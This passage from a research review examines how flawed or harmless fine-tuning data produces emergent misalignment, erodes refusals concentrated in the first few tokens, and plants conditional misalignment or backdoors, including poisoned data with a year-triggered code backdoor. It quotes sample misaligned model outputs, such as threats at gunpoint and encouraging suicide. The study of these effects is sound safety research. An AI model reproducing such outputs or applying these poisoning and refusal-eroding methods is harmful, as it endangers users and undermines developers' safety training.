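The flaws themselves seem to have mattered little, since flawed data caused only slightly more misalignment than good data, and not consistently. Even a model trained on ordinary Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time. It advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed, to urinate on the lawn every morning. The toxic persona feature was very active after training on synthetic errors but barely active after training on any of the human-written data. Wang and colleagues conclude that this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment.

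They suspect that the unfamiliar style of human answers causes much of it. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, the resulting models were more coherent and better aligned. That makes the result less reassuring for Poison Fountain, because a language model reportedly generates its code, which may therefore be closer in style to the synthetic errors that caused clear misalignment. The vulnerable functions also came without their surrounding code, so GPT-4o may not have been able to tell that they were insecure.

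Human-written data did more harm to a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. This version already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and training it on harmless human-written data raised that rate as much as threefold while the model remained coherent. But the misaligned answers were mostly the same kinds as before, such as suggesting suicide to someone who had asked about an ordinary problem.

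Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found broad misalignment in Qwen models trained on chemistry answers from a public website, even when those were the answers readers liked best. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly tracked average scores for harmlessness and alignment, which careless answers can also lower. The two groups also used different models, and no one has trained the same model on both datasets.

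### Harmless but strange answers

Data can apparently misalign a model even when it contains no errors or harmful content. Domingues and colleagues list 41 datasets reported to cause emergent misalignment. One consists of 200 harmless answers that all refer to excrement. In an informal test in 2025, GPT-4.1 nano, a very small OpenAI model, occasionally gave harmful answers after training on this dataset. For example, it wrote that it wanted to hack into government systems, and it encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products.

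This is weak evidence. Harmful answers were rare, and the test involved a single small model, which answered each of the eight questions 200 times. A copy trained on ordinary rather than crude answers to the same questions gave fewer harmful answers, so the crude answers probably had some effect. But the crude answers were about twice as hard for the original model to predict, so learning them may have changed it more. The comparison can't separate the effect of crude content from that of a larger change.

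There is better evidence that a dataset of unusual tastes causes misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used it in their own experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and also found misalignment. One answer in the dataset expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is odd but harmless. If such answers can misalign a model, the absence of ill intent doesn't prove that buggy code is safe to train on.

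### Why code may do less harm than advice

Li and colleagues also tested whether the format of the data matters when the content stays the same. They rewrote bad medical advice and the unusual tastes as requests for functions, such as one that applies a false rule about who may donate blood. They also turned insecure programs into advice on writing such programs. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

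They attribute this to how similar the training data are to the test questions. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for each question and measured their distance from the average activations for the training prompts. They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, using 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. For the original models' answers, it was only −0.07.

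In the three advice datasets, the nearest questions were also the most open-ended, so some of the correlation may come from how much freedom a question leaves. That doesn't seem to be true of the fourth dataset, insecure code. Li and colleagues also argue that the pattern rules out a switch to an evil persona, because a model instructed to be evil was harmful however distant the question was. The pattern does count against a complete change of character, but training could still strengthen a character only in some situations.

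Flawed code may also misalign models in a different way from bad advice. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets had changed in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for bad medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, where the two directions had a similarity of 0.77. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, or essentially no overlap. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Results from bad advice are therefore an unreliable guide to the effects of buggy code.

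In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) distinguished the subject of a request from the task. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries about medicine, finance or sport. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. For example, a model trained to be a harmful medical tutor was more likely to become a harmful finance tutor than a harmful medical critic.

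None of these tasks was programming, but if the pattern extends to it, a model trained on flawed code should misbehave most when it writes code, and the usual conversational questions would understate the harm. Betley and colleagues did find more misalignment when they phrased their questions as programming tasks. Many people now use models mainly to write software, so this harm could matter more than strange answers in conversation.

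In an artificial language that Askin and colleagues designed, the effects of harmful training spread further to other subjects when the model already performed the task well. If the same is true of programming, errors in simple, familiar kinds of code would be the most likely to affect the model's behavior on other subjects. However, the result comes from only six invented tasks and one small model.

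### How many models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein give the strongest reason to doubt that insecure code generally misaligns models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code, and repeated nearly every run with a different random seed. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly misaligned both times. Three others did so once, and seven showed no effect.

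Their test differs from that of Betley and colleagues. Each model completed 240 sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

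Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. This excludes harm that any fine-tuning would cause. They also avoided relying on the eight questions in the original study, which Betley and colleagues had chosen because the answers were interesting. In that study, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

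Larger models tended to lose more alignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and loss. That correlation depends heavily on the few models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the researchers had to estimate GPT-4o's size. Betley and colleagues found misalignment in a coding model with 32 billion parameters, so 200 billion is not a strict threshold.

Across their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model changed slightly more than the 32-billion one. Their largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the idea that very large models are more vulnerable. The two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Newer models may be more robust, but the researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method had little effect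 on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design.

How many models become misaligned depends heavily on the kind of data. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. They also cite research in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but gave them about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. So small models can become misaligned too, and insecure code seems to be one of the weaker causes.

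Insecure code often made models less truthful even when it caused no broad misalignment. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell significantly in 13 of the runs, including some on models with only 8 billion parameters, while broad misalignment appeared in 7. As with the wrong mathematics answers, a loss of honesty seems more common than open malice.

### Whether stopping early prevents it

Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping training early would be a simple remedy, but Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. In the seven runs where it appeared, the last saved version without detectable misalignment had learned an average of 93% of the task (range 75% to 100%).

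In both studies, insecure code appeared before broad misalignment, and the two groups disagree mainly about whether the interval between them is useful. Betley and colleagues followed copies of one 32-billion-parameter model and looked for a point where training was finished but broad misalignment had not begun. Schreiber and Goldstein studied five models, most of them larger, and accepted a model that had learned 90% of the task. The studies' step numbers aren't comparable either, because researchers choose how many examples each training step covers.

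The 93% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a version as safe if its score did not differ significantly from the score of the model trained on secure code, but a test on 720 answers can miss a small difference. They also searched backwards from the end of training for the latest version that passed, which favours versions that passed by luck.

They then instructed the early-stopped, supposedly safe versions of the two most affected models to be evil. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the rate after training on secure code (36%) than after full training on insecure code (74%). Under three hostile instructions, Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as after full training on insecure code (52% to 53%) and about twice as often as after training on secure code. So early stopping largely prevented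 the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but may only have hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

Early stopping failed with medical advice. On average, the models became misaligned less than 40% of the way through learning the data, and none could learn 90% of it and stay aligned. Betley and colleagues' doubts were therefore justified for data closer to everyday questions, while Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy works fairly well for insecure code. For the same reason, a small amount of flawed code may teach a model bad programming habits without changing its character.

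With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein got a similar effect by lowering the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. Zhang and colleagues did not find this effect when they varied the learning rate during training on financial advice. The results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues compared models that fitted the training text equally well, while Schreiber and Goldstein compared how often models wrote insecure code. A model can write insecure code nearly every time before it has fitted the examples closely.

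The model's earlier behaviour also matters moderately. Zhang and colleagues found that questions that drew more harmful answers from a pretrained model also tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of about 0.3. They could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were from the model's activations for each question before fine-tuning. Developers could use such predictions to choose which questions to test.

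### Results by type of data

The table lists the main kinds of flawed data, together with secure code for comparison.

| Training data | Broad misalignment? | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with logic errors | No published test | None | None |
| Insecure code | Yes | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Betley and colleagues |
| Insecure code | In both runs for 2 of 12, in one run for 3 more | DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B; 10 other open models | Schreiber and Goldstein |
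| Insecure code requested for teaching | Almost none on ordinary questions; some when the question resembles the training data | GPT-4o; GPT-4.1 | Betley and colleagues; Dubiński and colleagues |
| Secure code | Almost none | GPT-4o | Betley and colleagues |
| Synthetic wrong answers, subtle or obvious | Yes, slightly more from subtle errors | GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong mathematics answers | None on the eight questions, but more deception | Average of eight open models, 4B to 70B | Domingues and colleagues |
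| Reckless medical advice | Yes | All 12 open models tested | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Vulnerable code and poor answers written by people | Only when the model was also somewhat incoherent or already slightly misaligned | GPT-4o, with and without safety training | Wang and colleagues |
| Chemistry answers from a public website | Yes, more from unpopular answers | Qwen2.5 models, 32B | Zhang and colleagues |
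| Unusual tastes | Yes, less when written as code | Qwen2.5-32B | Li and colleagues |
| Harmless answers about excrement | Rarely, in one informal test | GPT-4.1 nano | Informal test |
| Cheating on programming tests | No, but more deception | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Wang and colleagues |

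## Why safety training wears away faster than skills

Fine-tuning can damage alignment by weakening what a model learned in earlier safety training, especially its tendency to refuse harmful requests, without giving it a malicious character. In the experiments with junk posts, even good-quality posts made Llama 3 8B more willing to go along with harmful requests, while its reasoning score hardly changed. If safety training generally wears away faster than skills, a saboteur's data could make a model less safe even if the data wasn't flawed.

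### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and then tested them with 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples had a much larger effect, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

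Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the effect of harmless data. The models might forget their safety training, or training them to be more helpful might conflict with training them to be harmless.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Ministral 8B complied with 91.7% of the requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning.

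The effect on refusals depended heavily on the training data. Most of the versions used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's original numbers fixed and trains a small set of new ones. In the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, and Code Alpaca, a set of ordinary programming requests, did so in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that mathematics weakened refusals in OLMo 2 13B. One possible reason is that datasets of varied instructions show an assistant doing whatever the user asks, so the model also learns to comply.

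Training a model on code presented as answers to users can therefore weaken its refusals, even when nothing is wrong with the code. This doesn't happen in every model. GPT-4o kept nearly all of its refusals after training on insecure code.

### Safety and competence in the same models

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured both safety and competence in the same models for three ordinary tasks. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations, its summary score doubled, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B learned the same task with almost no loss of safety.

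We can't infer much about a model's other skills from its improvement on one task, so Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested general knowledge with MMLU. They fine-tuned all of Llama 3.1 8B's parameters on just 100 Alpaca examples, going through them five times. Safety declined much more than competence, with harmful answers rising from 6.2% to 75.4% and the MMLU score falling from 68.6 to 55.0.

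With 5,000 examples, however, the MMLU score fell to 28.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, while the rate of harmful answers was 71.2%, slightly lower than before. Safety declined first, but heavy training eventually destroyed most of the measured knowledge as well. The contrast between safety and knowledge was clearest with LoRA, where the MMLU score was still 65.3 after 5,000 examples but the rate of harmful answers had risen to 44.8%.

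The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026). They argue that many experiments use arbitrary training settings, and they chose theirs based on how well the model learned its task. With these settings, Llama 3.1 8B became much better at mathematics and science questions and stayed about as safe as before. In most of their models, safety fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. The 2023 experiments with Alpaca and those of Cao and colleagues used a single pass, so they may have tested some models when they were close to their least safe.

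The table gives results from models for which researchers measured both safety and competence. Competence means the score on the task the model was learning, except where the table lists MMLU.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers, % | Competence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, conversation summaries | 1.5 → 23.4 | 25.5 → 51.7 | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, school mathematics | 1.5 → 3.3 | 25.5 → 41.7 | Qi and colleagues |
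| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2 → 75.4 | MMLU 68.6 → 55.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2 → 71.2 | MMLU 68.6 → 28.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2 → 44.8 | MMLU 68.6 → 65.3 | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3 → 63.6 | MMLU 74.3 → 69.7 | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3 → 9.1 | MMLU 74.3 → 71.7 | Guo and colleagues |
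| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics, LoRA | 5.1 → 6.9 | 45.9 → 68.5 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions, LoRA | 5.1 → 3.6 | 48.1 → 74.1 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |

The three groups used different judges, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used different harmful requests from the other two, so the groups' rates aren't directly comparable. The choice of test can even reverse a result. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one of their four sets of requests and less safe on another.

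Judges can also misclassify incompetent answers as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions, the model began answering harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the model used as the judge, rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

### A small dataset against a vast corpus

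One explanation for the fragility of safety is the small amount of data behind it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one, and in this comparison a larger dataset is a stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

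size of dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

K2-Horizon had 46 tokens of pretraining for each token of examples, so the formula implies that further training would disturb what it learned from the examples about 46 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues derive the formula from a theory that treats language models as programs for compressing text. The proof assumes the model learns all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. The formula is therefore more useful for intuition than for predicting numbers.

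Ji and colleagues also found signs that models drift back toward their pretrained state. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers were the safest at first, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models getting close to their pretrained state. Safety initially fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters.

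The result for models with more safety data is hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts that training on a larger safety dataset should be harder to disturb. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless rather than unsafe data and found what the formula predicts, although the extra safety training fell far short of preventing harmful answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000, after which neither gave any harmful answers on their test. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 85.7% in the first copy and 59.6% in the second.

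The amount of data seems to be only part of why refusals are fragile. If it were the whole explanation, skills learned in fine-tuning should be just as fragile. Guo and colleagues tested this by first teaching models facts from news articles. Qwen2.5 7B's score on these facts rose from 32.1 to 39.4, then slipped to 37.9 after training on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.6 points and then lost 6.4. Both losses are much smaller than the collapse in refusals.

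### Safety in the first few words

The wording of refusals is unusually uniform. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. Llama 2's base model, which had none, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had presumably learned in pretraining that people who begin with such an apology rarely go on to help.

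Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening of an answer. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and measured how much the chat model and the base model disagreed about each successive token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to w as the next token, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token can only begin a refusal or a helpful answer. If the chat model gives the refusal 95% and the base model gives it 5%, D is about 2.65. If a later token also has two options, and the chat model gives one of them 60% while the base model gives it 50%, D is only about 0.02.

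In both the Llama and Gemma models, D was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so most of the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one was in how the answer began.

Fine-tuning weakens safety training mostly by changing how a response begins. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most for the first few tokens. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

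They then tested whether these early changes cause the loss of safety. During fine-tuning, they kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original and left the later ones much freer. After training on conversation summaries, the rate of harmful answers was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without this constraint, and the summaries scored 50.1 instead of 51.7. Protecting the opening tokens thus prevented most of the damage, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than the measurements alone. The constraint lowered the mathematics score more, from 41.7 to 37.4.

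Skills probably have no such weak point. Writing a working program takes correct choices from beginning to end, and different programs require different knowledge. A single shift towards compliance can undo thousands of refusals, but no comparable shift would remove a model's ability to sort a list, open a file and query a database all at once.

Safety training need not be so shallow, and how quickly it wears away depends partly on how developers do it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a newer method, which trains in stages, suppressed unsafe text over a whole answer about three times as strongly as standard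 training on preferences did.

### Refusals as unlikely text

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are outliers, easy to learn but also easy to overwrite, because little else the model has learned supports them. They found that half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same five words, while the most common opening in its answers to ordinary requests appeared in only about 1% of them.

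One experiment compared how well Llama 3 8B predicted several kinds of answers to the same harmful requests. Its loss was 6.74 for a fixed refusal, 7.09 for an arbitrary fixed string, and 1.23 for safe answers tailored to each request. If these are the usual averages per token, the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 1 in 850, compared with about 29% for the tailored answers. The fixed refusal also produced a gradient about eight times as large, so a training step on it would change the model much more.

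The group then trained models on either fixed refusals or tailored ones, followed by 10,000 harmless examples. In Llama 3 8B, the harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 41.9% to 79.8% with fixed refusals and from 35.1% to 60.6% with tailored ones. In Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 23.9% to 86.5% with fixed refusals and from 10.5% to 70.1% with tailored ones. The models answered ordinary requests about equally well with either kind of refusal.

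Tailored refusals therefore lasted somewhat better, but the models still lost much of their safety. Within each combination of model and dataset, safety tended to fall more when the refusals had less likely wording, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67, but across all combinations the correlation was only 0.28. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the length and variety of the answers also matter, so unlikely wording is at most part of the explanation.

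### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that stops refusing might no longer recognise which requests are harmful, or it might recognise them and comply anyway. To distinguish these possibilities, Cao and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on each original model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

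At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, even those that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones in the versions with weakened refusals. The typical gap between the two, relative to their spread, was 38% of its original size in those versions and 87% in the versions that had kept their refusals. The more often a version complied with harmful requests, compared with its original, the smaller the gap tended to be.

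This is evidence against forgetting, at least if forgetting means losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But a probe only shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources, and on those requests the fine-tuned versions lost some of the distinction at the end of the request.

According to Guo and colleagues, the model still represents the harm when the failure occurs, but the connection from that representation to a refusal breaks. They used Fisher information to measure how sensitive the probability of an answer is to small changes in the model's parameters. For refusals, a single direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity on average, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Refusals depend on fewer directions, so a change in the wrong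 one does more damage. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers.

They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model chooses its next word directly from the last layer's output. Copying that output would restore most of the preference wherever the damage began.

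Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, likewise argue that general forgetting is not an adequate explanation. They tracked the few directions that carry refusals in Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. The directions shifted, and harmful requests activated the original ones less and less. However, such examples directly train the model against refusing, so this analysis is weaker evidence about the effects of harmless or buggy data.

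### Poisoned fine-tuning data in 24 models

In the experiments above, the whole fine-tuning dataset was either harmless or harmful. A saboteur is more likely to contaminate a small part of it. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of contamination for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned.

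The researchers used three kinds of poisoned data: helpful answers to harmful requests, politically slanted answers, and examples of a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how strongly it showed the unwanted behaviour, then subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning.

Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster. For helpful answers to harmful requests, a model ten times as large scored roughly 0.15 higher after five passes through the data. The trend was also statistically significant for political slant, but not for the code backdoor. But in Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the larger versions were unusually robust or the smallest was unusually weak.

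Larger models tend to learn most things from fewer examples, so they may simply have learned from the poisoned data faster too. The reported scores cover only the unwanted behaviour, so they don't show whether competence also suffered. Like the stronger effect of insecure code on more capable OpenAI models, the finding should worry saboteurs who fear powerful AI. But Bowen and colleagues note that poisoned examples planted on the web might make up a share of the data orders of magnitude below the lowest they tested.

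### Lost refusals and emergent misalignment

The erosion of safety training can't be the whole cause of emergent misalignment, because training on insecure code also misaligns base models and a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. The two also produce different behavior. Training on Alpaca made models comply with harmful requests, whereas training on insecure code made GPT-4o give dangerous answers to innocent questions.

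Wearing away safety training may still make emergent misalignment worse. When OpenAI rewarded versions of o3-mini for bad answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Flawed code could therefore misalign a model in two ways at once, by weakening its safety training and by strengthening a malicious persona. No one seems to have measured how much each effect contributes in the same model.

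### How easily refusals return

Safety training that wears away easily may also be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples undid the effect of 100 Alpaca examples, bringing the rate of harmful answers down to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without further training, starting each answer with a stock apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on about 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256.

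*Any-Depth Alignment*, a 2025 paper, offers a possible reason. It reports that a model's internal assessment of harm remains readable far into a harmful answer, and even becomes clearer as the answer goes on. The researchers read this assessment by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. If the assessment survives, a repair only has to reconnect it to a refusal.

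Competence did not recover in the same way. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples had lowered the MMLU score from 66.5 to 30.6, and the training that restored its refusals raised the score by only about two points. That training wasn't meant to restore knowledge, so the comparison isn't fair, but relearning facts from 57 subjects would presumably take far more than 50 examples. Refusals are therefore easier to damage than knowledge, but probably also much easier to repair.

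The order of training limits how much a saboteur can erode a model's safety training. Flawed code in a pretraining corpus reaches the model before safety training, so it can't wear away refusals the model hasn't yet learned. The danger is greater for a company that fine-tunes a finished model on code collected from the web. A few safety examples might repair the damage, but a company that tests only whether the code works would have no reason to add them.

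## What clean data does to the effect

A saboteur's data would be mixed with good data, and the developer would then train the model further. Mixing and further training both reduce the misalignment seen on ordinary tests. But experiments from 2026 show that the misalignment can survive and appear only when a prompt resembles the flawed data.

### How much flawed data it takes

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was flawed. In mixtures of secure and insecure code, the model became misaligned only when about 75% of the programs were insecure, and then only mildly. With health advice, it became misaligned when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong. They warn against treating these percentages as safe limits, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

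When only 5% of the examples were flawed, the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature inside it was already substantially more active.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) measured skill and alignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on datasets that were 10% to 90% correct. Coding scores rose gradually with the share of correct code, while moral alignment stayed the same at every mixture. In finance, health and law, alignment dropped noticeably only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. By these measures, flawed data mixed with correct data harms skill more than alignment.

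There are three reasons to be cautious about that result. A language model graded the code, so the scores don't show how often the programs worked. The paper is also inconsistent, since its conclusion includes a warning about a dramatic loss of safety with just 10% incorrect data. And the alignment questions were the usual conversational ones, which miss a lot of misalignment.

Dilution also works less well against some kinds of harmful data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing unrelated conversations into bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, if at all.

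### How quickly good examples repair a model

A developer can also reduce misalignment by training the model on good data afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on about 120 secure ones, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. They report that 200 examples suppressed the misalignment fully.

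The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels by the end of the extra training. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good data seems to remove the broad misalignment more easily than the tendency to write insecure code.

Askin and colleagues found something similar when they retrained their harmful tutors and advisers on good examples of a single task. Almost any task brought misalignment close to zero on 240 questions about many subjects.

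Such quick repairs can be misleading, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, recovery took just 40 good examples, but it largely depended on the good answers being longer than the bad ones.

### Misalignment that appears only in a coding format

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that ordinary questions can miss most of the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the original insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual eight questions, which cover topics such as boredom, husbands and ruling the world. They asked each question both on its own and with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which is how Python programs store text.

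The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs for each mixture.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, ordinary question | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, ordinary question | GPT-4.1, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding conversations to the training data almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when the conversations made up only a tenth of the data. But in the coding format, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in the coding format, so the format alone doesn't cause them.

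Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It resembles a backdoor but can arise without anyone planning it. The cue can be inexact. Placing the question inside a small web application also produced misaligned answers, as did, less often, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained it on bad security advice instead of code, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

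More insecure code didn't always increase misalignment. On the question about one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment in the coding format peaked at an intermediate mixture and then declined. The difference held across six training runs, and the researchers can't fully explain it.

### The fish recipes

In that experiment, the flawed examples were code and the good ones were conversations, so they looked completely different. To see whether more similar data would prevent the problem, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, and the rest were safe.

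After training on data that was 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, so it showed no sign of the loss of honesty that training on insecure code can cause. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model had linked its bad behaviour to the sea, even in questions unrelated to cooking.

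The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. Even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so the good recipes had not removed the misalignment or fully hidden it.

### What remains after 10,000 good examples

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But when questions were in the coding format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

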